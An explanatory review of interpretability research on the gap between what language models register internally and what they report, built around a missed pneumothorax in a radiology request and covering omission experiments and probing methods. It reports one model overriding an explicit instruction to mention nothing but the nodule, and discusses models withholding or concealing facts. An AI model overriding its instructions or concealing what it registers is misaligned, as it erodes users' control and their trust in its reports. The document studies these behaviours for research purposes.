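# Probing AI models for information they register internally but do not report

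## What does it mean for a model to register a fact and not report it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text, and often images, as input and generates text in reply. To produce the reply, the network computes long lists of numbers that encode information about the input, and only a fraction of that information appears in the reply. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such networks, has produced tools for reading and altering these numbers. When a fact is missing from an answer, researchers can use these tools to test whether the network registered the fact without reporting it or never registered it.

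A model has *registered* a fact when the fact is present in its internal numbers in some testable sense. It has *reported* the fact when it states it in the final answer, the text the user sees. The *verbalisation gap* is the difference between what researchers can show the model has registered and what it reports.

Suppose a user gives a model a written description of a chest scan with two findings. One is a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer and that doctors usually follow over weeks or months. The other is a tension pneumothorax, in which air has leaked into the space around a lung, collapsed the lung, and is pressing on the heart. It can kill quickly. The user asks for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The model writes a competent page on the nodule's size, the cancer risk and the follow-up imaging, but does not mention the pneumothorax.

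In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) built 64 radiology scenarios of this kind and found that models often left out the second finding when given an ordinary request about the nodule. The pneumothorax is a *co-present finding*, a fact in the same input that the instruction does not ask for. A request about the nodule alone is a *narrow instruction*, while an *open instruction* asks for everything of note. Shin counts an omission only if the same model reports the pneumothorax on the same input under an open instruction. This *reportability control* excludes cases where the model could not recognise the finding.

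### From tokens to text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in detail. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a rare word like "pneumothorax" usually takes several. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation.

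Each layer updates the hidden state at position *i* by adding to it:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i^{\text{old}} + \text{attention}_i + \text{feedforward}_i$$

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to every position up to and including *i*, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the running total at *i*, which researchers call the residual stream.

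In the early layers, the hidden states at the word "pneumothorax" encode little more than which tokens make up the word. In later layers, they may encode that the air is on the left side or that the finding is an emergency. This information can influence the answer only if attention moves it from the token positions of the description to the positions where the model computes the answer.

At the top layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a fixed matrix (the unembedding). The result is one score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

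$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The difference between two logits is a *logit margin*, and *e* raised to that margin gives the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by probability. The chosen token is added to the input and the computation repeats until the rule picks the token that marks the end of the answer. The model therefore mentions the pneumothorax only if, at some step, the rule picks a token that begins such a mention.

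### Adding images

If the input is the scan itself, the model must first convert the pixels into vectors that a transformer can process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A small network, the *connector*, converts those vectors to the width that the language model uses. The language model then processes the converted vectors, which are called *visual tokens*. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the closely related Qwen2.5-VL, visual tokens occupy positions in the context just as the embeddings of other tokens do.

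Connectors differ in how much they compress an image. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare three models that each start from 576 patch vectors. LLaVA passes on 576 visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring patches into 144, and Idefics2 reduces the image to 64.

Some models depart from this plan. Llama 3.2 gives the language model access to the image through extra attention layers. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) examines encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, which has no pretrained vision encoder and feeds pixel patches to the language model through a light embedding. A missed finding in such a model cannot be attributed to a separate encoder.

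In most current vision-language models, the image comes before the question, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hidden states of the visual tokens therefore cannot depend on the question. They encode the same information about the pneumothorax whether or not the user asks about it.

### Where the pneumothorax can drop out

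The earliest loss happens before any language processing. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on an open medical model, describes converting a CT volume into at most 85 slices, evenly spaced if the scan has more, each rescaled to 896 × 896 pixels. A tension pneumothorax is far too big to fall between slices, but a sliver of air at the top of a lung might. The conversion also maps the scanner's density scale onto three colour channels. Two of them cover the ranges for soft tissue and the brain, and both free air and normal lung fall below those ranges. Only the widest channel, from −1,024 to 1,024, separates air from lung. Free air sits near −1,000 and healthy lung somewhere around −850, so the difference takes up about 7% of that channel, which an encoder may or may not pick up.

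Information may also be lost at the connector. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector and found that many of them changed. For Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the ranking information disappeared, yet retrieval of similar bird photographs improved, so the connector may rearrange information without losing it. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to showing a loss at this step, because the positions of points in a chart were fully recoverable from the vision encoders but less so from the language models behind them.

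A written description poses no optical problem, since the words are in the input, but it may not state the diagnosis. It might mention a thin pleural line with no lung markings beyond it and never use the word "pneumothorax". The model then has to infer the diagnosis before it can register it.

If the model does encode the finding, the hidden states over the description can contain it while attention at the answer positions draws only on the nodule. Oliver calls this incomplete routing in the research notes *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis for cases where changes to an image register in the vision encoder but don't affect the answer.

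The finding can also affect the logits but still go unreported because another token scores higher. Suppose the model has just finished the paragraph on the nodule. The marker that ends the answer has a logit of 6.0, and "Additionally", which would open a sentence on the pneumothorax, has 4.6 (the numbers are invented). The margin of 1.4 makes stopping about four times as probable as continuing. Greedy decoding would always stop, while random sampling would go on to the pneumothorax in roughly one run out of five if these were the only two candidates. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) argues that many errors about images arise this way, because models encode the visual evidence about as strongly when they fail as when they succeed, and the final margin determines the outcome. Oliver also describes attention heads that lower the score of any token that has already appeared,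 which could suppress "pneumothorax" here because it is already in the description.

Many models also generate a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that precedes the final answer. The chain of thought may mention the pneumothorax ("there is also a large left pneumothorax, but the question is about the nodule") even though the answer omits it. In that case, the logits have already favored the finding once, and it is lost between the chain of thought and the answer.

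Finally, the model may withhold the finding because it follows an instruction, or because its training taught it to conceal facts of that sort. These explain why the omission happens more than where in the model it happens, since an instruction still has to act through routing or through the logits. Critics could object that a model which answers only the question it was given is doing its job. Shin replies that task instructions produce the blindness in people too. In the well-known experiment, some viewers miss a person in a gorilla suit because they were told to count basketball passes. This reply works better for a request for a detailed work-up, which doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, than for Shin's instruction to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. A model that leaves out other findings under that instruction is simply obeying it.

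A good answer also leaves out most of what the model registers. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a model should discard whatever is irrelevant to the question, and it treats traces of other facts in the output scores as a privacy risk. Nobody needs to be told about a shirt button visible on the scan, but leaving out the pneumothorax could harm the patient.

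### Three senses of "registered"

People often say that a model "knows" about the pneumothorax. Oliver's notes treat this as shorthand for a claim about a particular readout, and different readouts can give conflicting results.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a fact from a model's hidden states. A fact is *decodable* if a probe can recover it. To probe for a pneumothorax, researchers would collect the model's hidden states on many scan descriptions, some with a pneumothorax and some without, fit the classifier, and test it on new descriptions. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, whether or not the model uses it.

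A fact is *causally used* if changing the hidden states that carry it changes the output. The standard test is *activation patching*, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. For example, they might replace the states that carry the pneumothorax with states from a run on a scan with clear lungs.

A fact is *verbalisable* if the model's hidden states hold it in a form the model can put into words when a prompt calls for it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, defines this precisely in terms of how strongly a hidden state tends, on average across many contexts, to make the model output a given word now or later.

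Suppose a probe detects the pneumothorax with near-perfect accuracy, but patching in activations from a scan with clear lungs leaves the nodule report word for word the same. The finding is then decodable, but the model doesn't use it for this answer. Conversely, a linear probe may miss information that is tangled in the hidden states, even though patching it changes the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both mismatches in a single vision model that counts shapes.

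Suppose the nodule report recommends a same-day referral, when a nodule of that size would normally get a repeat scan in three months. Patching in activations from clear lungs changes the recommendation back to the three-month scan. When asked for its reasons, the model cites only the nodule. The pneumothorax is then causally used but not verbalisable, at least under that question. The Anthropic paper describes a roughly similar real case. A model continuing a passage breaks its lines at about the right width, which requires some count of characters, but no number appears among the words its hidden states are ready to produce.

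A model can also hold a fact that it could put into words but that does not affect what it is writing. In another of the Anthropic experiments, the model continues a Spanish passage. The word "Spanish" is readable in its hidden states, but when it is swapped for "French", the model still continues in Spanish. The pneumothorax could be present in the same way in the hidden states behind the nodule report, available to any follow-up question but without effect on the text. Models can also fail to report some decodable facts even when a prompt asks for them directly. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified the capabilities a query demands on all three scales 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the model's own stated classifications.

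These distinctions limit what the reportability control can establish. It shows that the model can report the pneumothorax under another instruction, but not that the finding was in verbalisable form during the narrow run, because the open instruction may set off computation that the narrow one does not. If the description comes before the instruction, its hidden states are the same under both instructions, and any difference arises later, at the positions of the instruction and the answer. If the instruction comes first, the description's hidden states may also differ. In the Anthropic experiments, changing the question placed before a passage changed which of the passage's properties appeared in verbalisable form.

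### Why the place matters

The omission looks the same on the page wherever it happened, but the repairs differ. Veikherman and colleagues draw the main line between evidence that a model never encoded, which calls for a better vision encoder, and evidence that it encoded and failed to use, which calls for better ways of finding and routing what is already there. For the pneumothorax the options are roughly these:

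| Where the finding drops out | What could bring it back |
|---|---|
| Slicing, encoder or connector | More slices, a better encoder, more training images with the finding |
| Between the scan and the answer | An open instruction, a separate question about other findings, training that rewards unrequested urgent findings |
| At the final logits | A different decoding rule, several sampled answers |
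| Between the reasoning and the answer | A check of the answer against the reasoning |
| Withheld under an instruction | A reworded instruction that makes room for emergencies |
| Withheld through training | Retraining, or a readout that bypasses the answer |

If the old model had already encoded the air, a hospital gains little by buying one with a sharper encoder. Rewording the prompt doesn't help if the air fell between two slices and was never in the input. Shin tried one of the simpler repairs, giving a second model open-ended instructions to look for what the first had left out, and it restored every omitted finding in a test of 24 scenarios. This worked because the scenarios were text, so the omitted finding was always in the input for the second model to use.

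The table's rows overlap in practice. When a pneumothorax is only weakly encoded, attention has less signal to pass on, and the finding is more likely to receive a lower logit than a competing answer. A better encoder and a better prompt may therefore each recover some of the same cases.

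## How do researchers build cases where the omitted fact is known?

To decide how to fix a model that missed a pneumothorax, researchers first need to know that the pneumothorax was in the input. The surest way to know is to insert it themselves. Psychologists have planted objects in front of people for decades, and the experiments on models copy their designs.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, and placed a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the 24 missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something visible and unexpected while attending to another task.

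Radiologists miss real findings in the same way. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews an experiment in which 33 of 50 radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a large breast mass. It also mentions a case in which physicians checking the placement of surgical hardware on a CT scan overlooked a collapsed lung.

As with AI models, it is unclear whether people who miss such things have still registered them. Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes five studies in which Makaela Nartker and colleagues tested about 25,000 people and found that they perceive some of what they seem to miss.

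Radiologists also miss things they are actively looking for. After finding one abnormality, they become less likely to find a second in the same image, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes three possible explanations. Radiologists may stop searching too early, they may start looking for more abnormalities of the same kind, or the first find may still be occupying their attention and working memory. Each explanation has some experimental support, but none accounts for all the results.

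Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, superimposed faint faces on photographs of forests and made three versions of each scene, one with a face that was easy to spot, one with a face that was hard to spot and one with both. The hard face was identical in both versions that contained it. Ordinary participants found it 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when the easy face was there too. For 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. Ordinary participants who missed the hard face had searched for about 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one. This suggests that stopping early was a substantial cause of the extra misses.

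Neither effect quite matches the example of the pneumothorax beside the nodule. As *How did I miss that?* points out, satisfaction of search concerns targets that the person is looking for, and the second target is typically of the same type as the first. An incidental finding is usually of a different type, and nobody asked the person to look for it.

### Changing only the instruction

The gorilla test works only once per person. Hults and colleagues explain that after the first surprise, participants start watching for others, so the test no longer measures inattentional blindness. A model retains nothing from earlier trials if each request starts a new conversation, so an experimenter can give it the same input under several instructions and compare the answers item by item.

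Shin used this design in June 2026. The 64 radiology texts combine eight nodule descriptions with eight critical findings, including the tension pneumothorax, free air under the diaphragm, a widened aorta and bone lesions. A program assembled the texts from templates, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Shin gave each text to four models under three instructions. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the strict one told the model to report the nodule and mention nothing else, and the open one asked for all clinically significant findings. An answer counted as reporting the critical finding only if two language models both judged that it did.

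For model *m* and item *i*, let *R* be 1 if the answer reports the critical finding and 0 if it doesn't. The item-level gap is

$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

A model's gap is averaged over the items that pass the reportability control, meaning those where the open report succeeds. The first term is always 1 on those items, so the average is the share of reportable findings that the model leaves out under the narrow instruction.

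Shin later ran 24 of the scenarios on three flagship models. These are the shares of answers that reported the critical finding:

| Model | Detailed work-up | Nodule only | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
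| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83–0.96 | 0.83–0.96 | 1.00 |

(For Opus 4.8 the range covers both narrow instructions together.)

The first column matters most because people do ask for detailed work-ups and rarely forbid a model to mention anything else. GPT-4o did what the user asked in those cases but left out 92% of the critical findings. When Shin repeated the work-up requests three weeks later, GPT-4o completed the nodule assessment in 88% of the texts and omitted the critical finding in 80%.

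That repeat also suggests that the first numbers somewhat overstate the gap. In the original run, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, a limit Shin had set to match the expected length of the replies. In the repeat they read the whole answer, and the two GPT-4o models reported the finding in 19 to 20% of the texts, about twice as often as before. Some of the increase may come from warnings that appeared after the original cutoff. The vendors may also have changed the models in the meantime, and the study can't separate the two effects. A gap of roughly 0.8 is the safer figure for these models, and it is still very large.

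The 64 texts are also less varied than their number suggests, because they share sixteen building blocks. Allowing for this widens the 95% interval for Haiku's 0.53 to between 0.33 and 0.73. The GPT-5 figures rest on even less data, because the model's reasoning often used up the whole output allowance and left an empty answer. Only 9 usable pairs remained for the work-up and 21 for the strict instruction.

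A parallel set of 36 driving scenarios produced smaller gaps. In these, the target was a vehicle ahead, and the scene included a second hazard, such as a child entering the road. The four original models reported the hazard in 58 to 97% of cases when asked for the lead vehicle's status, and in 8 to 33% when told to report nothing else. Shin attributes the difference to salience. That seems plausible, but the two domains differ in many other ways, including how far a request for a vehicle's "status" could be read as asking what is about to happen to it.

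### Short answers leave more out

To find out what triggers the omission, Shin took 24 of the radiology texts and added zero to three questions about the nodule to a neutral request for a report. Every model reported the critical finding when no question was added, but a single question reduced the reporting rate to nearly zero.

Asking more questions did not worsen the results. Haiku's score went from 0.00 with one question to 0.88 with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. The average answer also grew, from 189 characters with one question to 435 with two and 1,046 with three, compared with 1,770 for the open request. Shin concludes that the omission depends more on the breadth of the answer than on the number of questions.

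This fits the idea that a mention of the pneumothorax competes with the token that ends the answer, since a longer answer has more points where the mention could begin. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models wrote longer answers too and still left the finding out. The experiment also changed the questions and the answer length together. Varying only a word limit while keeping the question fixed would separate their effects.

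### Stars on chest images

The image experiment is closer to the gorilla study. Shin took 12 thoracic images and added either a yellow star or a translucent disc to the left or right lung, which gave 48 pictures. One instruction was to count the pairs of ribs carefully. The open instruction was to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial.

GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96% of its open descriptions but never while counting ribs. For 21 images, it mentioned the star in the open description and omitted it when counting, and the reverse never happened. If the instruction made no difference, each of those 21 images would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of all 21 differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²¹, about one in a million.

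An open instruction that mentions artificial objects might tempt a model to claim one whether or not it is there. To check, Shin gave the models 11 of the images without any added object. None of the four claimed an artificial object while counting ribs, but some did under the open instruction. A standard measure from psychology, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two kinds of answer:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

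Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A model that reports an object equally often whether or not one is present gets a *d′* of 0, regardless of its accuracy.

| Model | Star reported while counting | Star reported when open | Open false alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.38 |
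| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 2.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 2.32 |

The hit rates used to compute *d′* combine stars and discs. GPT-4o found 86% of them but also claimed an object on 4 of the 11 clean images. Haiku found 73% and claimed none on the clean images, which is why its *d′* is higher. All four *d′* values are well above zero, so the open reports reflect real detection, although a few of GPT-4o's hits may be lucky guesses. With only 11 clean images, one false alarm more or less would change these values noticeably.

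A later audit by Shin found that two of the 12 images duplicated others, one was a labelled anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of radiographic equipment. Removing them left the two OpenAI models at zero under the counting task and did not change the direction of any difference.

### The model that mentioned it anyway

Claude Opus 4.8 kept reporting the critical finding under the narrow instructions. In one answer, it called the pneumothorax "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". In a harsher instruction, Shin forbade the model from mentioning any other finding or any safety caveat and told it that such mentions would count as failures. Opus 4.8 still reported the finding in 96% of 24 scenarios, and in 92 to 100% when Shin repeated the test.

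So a narrow instruction doesn't always lead to omission. Size and capability don't explain the exception well, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out nearly everything. Shin suspects that vendors differ in how they weight obedience and safety reporting in training, but outsiders can't check this without the training recipes.

For the other models, Shin's remedy was the second-model check that recovered all 24 omitted findings. GPT-4o mini wrote the nodule reports and mentioned none of the critical findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed each report alongside the original description. On 24 matched texts with no second critical finding, Claude raised three false alerts, a rate of 0.12. None of the alerts reported a nonexistent emergency. One flagged the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and two flagged missing statements about stability or normal findings.

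A false-alert rate of 12% may be tolerable in a small clinic but exhausting in a screening programme, where staff soon learn to ignore alerts. The critic's success is also not evidence of what GPT-4o mini had registered. Sonnet read the description itself, so it would have recovered the pneumothorax equally well if GPT-4o mini had never processed that sentence.

### Is the model just doing what it was told?

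Shin replies to the instruction-following objection that task instructions make people miss things too, and also supports this with a medical example. When asked to rule out melanoma, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity. On this view, a model that follows a badly posed question more faithfully will leave out more.

This argument is convincing as a point about safety, since the patient is no better off if the omission came from following instructions. But the analogy with human blindness has a gap, because in the human experiments somebody asks participants afterwards what they noticed. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked their radiologists three increasingly specific questions, and Hults and colleagues require either a direct question of this kind or an action that plainly reveals noticing. If a radiologist answers no to such questions, sticking to the task cannot by itself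 explain the omission.

Shin did not ask the models about the finding after they gave the narrow answer. The study therefore measures failure to volunteer the finding, which doesn't establish that the models failed to notice it. A follow-up question would help, but it wouldn't settle whether they had noticed, because the description is still in the conversation. A model can reread it, unlike a radiologist whose scan is no longer on the screen, so it could answer correctly even if the finding played no part in its first answer.

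The study shows that the models can report the finding but don't. It leaves open at what stage the finding was lost. Determining that would require the hidden states from the narrow run itself, which are unavailable because all seven models are closed and their vendors return only text.

The study has other weaknesses. One author designed, ran and scored everything. The judges were language models, and one of them, Haiku, was also a subject, although removing it as a judge of its own answers changed no rate by more than 0.05. The study also used stars and discs rather than diseases. In a pilot on real chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but omitted it when counting ribs. The judges disagreed too often about real findings for Shin to quantify the effect.

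No other group appears to have published a replication on newer models. The closest related work Shin cites is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan and colleagues, 2025). It found that models given faulty requests, such as a question about an object missing from the picture, often comply without pointing out the fault, though explicit prompting shows that they can detect it. The behaviour is similar, but the omitted fact is a defect in the prompt rather than a second finding in the input. Because Opus 4.8 differs so much from the other models, the gap may not be the same size in models released since June.

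### When the question covers every target

If models left things out because finding one target used up their capacity to find the next, they should also undercount when asked to count. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each of 300 images showed one to four letter Ts scattered among Ls, with 8, 16 or 32 letters in all, and the prompt asked how many Ts there were.

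Opus 4.8 gave the exact count on 96.7% of the images and GPT-5.5 on 99.3%. The models did not tend to undercount, and their errors did not become more negative as the number of targets or letters rose. They generated more reasoning tokens on harder images. On the most crowded ones, GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand per image, about ten times as many as Opus.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because Wick tested no human participants on this task and the human curve in the paper is a sketch of what earlier research predicts. The images also contain at most four targets, about the number that people can often take in at a glance. Counting can fail at higher numbers. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained on images with up to 50 objects began to give wrong counts just beyond that number, while a probe on its vision encoder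 still recovered the correct count up to 120.

Even so, the result narrows the explanations for Shin's gap. At least in these simple displays, finding one target doesn't stop a frontier model from finding the next if the question covers both. Satisfaction of search is therefore a poor explanation for the missing pneumothorax. The models that omitted it hadn't been asked about it, and they reported it when a request did ask.

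### A checklist for a sound test case

Four requirements follow from these experiments.

1. The experimenter must know exactly what is in the input. Ordinary hospital reports are not good enough, because radiologists leave things out as well. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists reviewed existing chest X-rays, and the original reports turned out to omit findings that at least one of the two could see, in up to 43.8% of cases for an enlarged heart. Counting a finding as present when either reader thinks it probable may overstate the problem, but a model scored against such reports would still get credit for repeating their omissions. Composed texts and drawn images avoid this, as do logic puzzles and mazes whose solutions a program can compute. Another option is to plant the fact during training, by teaching a model a secret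 and telling it not to reveal it.

2. Every input needs a twin without the fact, alike in everything else, as in the forest scenes of Hollingworth and colleagues. Otherwise a model that reports everything looks perfect. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes models that help to check chest X-ray reports. They record which findings an image shows, and a separate judge uses that record to accept or reject sentences from a report. When training penalised omissions, the models learned to list every finding in the record, with no detectable gain in telling present from absent. One of them marked a finding as present on 46.3% of the images for which a denial was correct, compared with 28.2% for a matched model trained without the penalty. Frontier models can fail this way too. In another of the tests by Wick, Opus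 4.8 claimed to see a tilted bar in about half of 100 images that contained only vertical ones. Probes and activation patching need such twins too.

3. The same model must report the fact on the same input under an open instruction. Models do miss obvious things even when asked directly. In Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, GPT-4o scored only 47.6 out of 100 at naming the features that made one object in a photograph stand out from the rest. That model is now old, but failures of this kind will look like omissions in any study that lacks the control. The wording of the open question should be fixed in advance, because it can change the result. In one surgical experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 4 of 32 participants reported noticing anything unusual, while 8 of the 32 reported a stray screw when asked about it specifically. A follow-up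 question after the narrow answer costs almost nothing and would bring the test closer to the human one.

4. The experimenter needs the model's weights, the trained numbers that define it. With them, researchers can record the hidden states during the narrow run, train probes on them and patch them. A closed model allows none of this, and its vendor may change it between one month and the next. The program that generates the 64 radiology texts is public, so anyone could run the same nodules and pneumothoraces through an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, and look inside while it writes the nodule report.

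## What does a probe on hidden states show, and what can it not show?

Fitting a probe to the hidden states of a model that writes a nodule report takes a few seconds on a laptop. Interpreting the probe's score is harder, especially when the prompt contains the fact the probe is meant to detect.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher first chooses a layer and a token position, commonly the last token of the prompt, just before the model generates anything. At that position, attention can draw on information from the whole prompt, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that this position also avoids contamination from generated text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how serious that contamination can be. They asked small models to write conclusions to logic problems and trained probes to predict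 which were correct. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did, or better.

Next, the researcher runs the model on many labelled inputs and saves one vector *x* per input. Each gets a label *y*, which is +1 if the scan contains an urgent finding and −1 if it doesn't. After rescaling every dimension to mean zero and unit variance, the researcher fits a logistic regression. *Structured but Silent* uses the standard form:

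$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The probe's score for an input is *w·x + b*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant. A score of 2 means a probability of 0.88 that the finding is urgent. That score adds 0.13 to the sum that training minimises if the finding is urgent, and 2.13 if it isn't. The term with λ penalises large weights (regularisation). This matters because a hidden state may have 4,096 dimensions and the researcher may have only a hundred examples, in which case some flat boundary will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

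Accuracy on the training examples is therefore uninformative, and accuracy on a randomly chosen test set isn't much better here. A random split of Shin's 64 radiology texts would put pneumothorax texts in both the training and test sets, so the probe could pass by recognising the word. A better test leaves a whole kind of case out of training. Villuri and colleagues had 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

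They also chose the layer using only the training structures. If a researcher tries all 32 layers of a model on the test set and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole structures instead of single examples, because twenty versions of one argument are not independent evidence.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe is trained on labels, so it may succeed because it has learned the task and not because the model had done the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the usual test for this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the model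 could encode these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The control task shows that the neural network probe could memorise nearly anything, although the two probes otherwise look equally good. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model being probed. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

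*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task as an unnaturally simple memory exercise, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps one label in the control. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that the method suits properties of single words and is harder to apply to properties of whole sentences. This limitation matters for urgency, which is a property of a sentence or a longer passage.

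The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will help when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC depending on the model.

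The obvious shortcut for a probe on the radiology texts is to memorise which findings are urgent. Testing it on a finding absent from the training set largely removes this shortcut, because the probe can't have memorised whether that finding is urgent. A control with random labels for each finding is still worth running because it takes little compute. It should score at chance on the held-out finding, and if it doesn't, something has leaked between the training and test sets.

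### How powerful should the probe be?

Hewitt and Liang's result is a reason to use simple probes, but a simple probe can miss information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* instead recommends the most powerful probe available, since the aim is to estimate how much information the hidden states contain.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain why both positions make sense. An intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans, in the sense that unlimited computation could recover them, yet it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a set *V* of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. The first step is the best average loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve on *Y* when given *X*:

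$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

Usable information is the improvement over predicting without *X*:

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose half the scans contain an urgent finding. Without the hidden state, the best prediction is a 50% chance of urgency for every scan, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit per scan. If the best linear probe lowers that loss to 0.3 bits, the hidden states hold 0.7 bits per scan of linearly usable information about urgency.

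Adding predictors to *V*, the set a probe can choose from, can never make the best one worse, so a richer probe will recover at least as much information, given enough data. With little data, it may overfit and do worse on new cases. A probe's score therefore depends on the kind of probe, and the claim that "the information is there" is incomplete unless the researcher says which kind was used.

Unlike ordinary information, usable information can also grow through computation. Decoding a coded message adds no information but makes its contents readable. A transformer's layers can do the same to a scan description. The last layer holds no fact about the patient that the text and the model's weights didn't already imply, but it may hold the urgency of a pneumothorax in a form that a linear probe can read.

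Linear probes are better suited to studying omissions, because a more powerful probe might do the medical reasoning itself. However, a linear probe's failure to find information is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that single-layer linear probes can miss information that is encoded non-linearly or spread over several layers.

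### Decodable information may go unused

Belinkov's main objection to probing is that the model and the probe are trained separately. The probe's success is evidence about the hidden states, but it is measured without using the model's own output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' hidden states.

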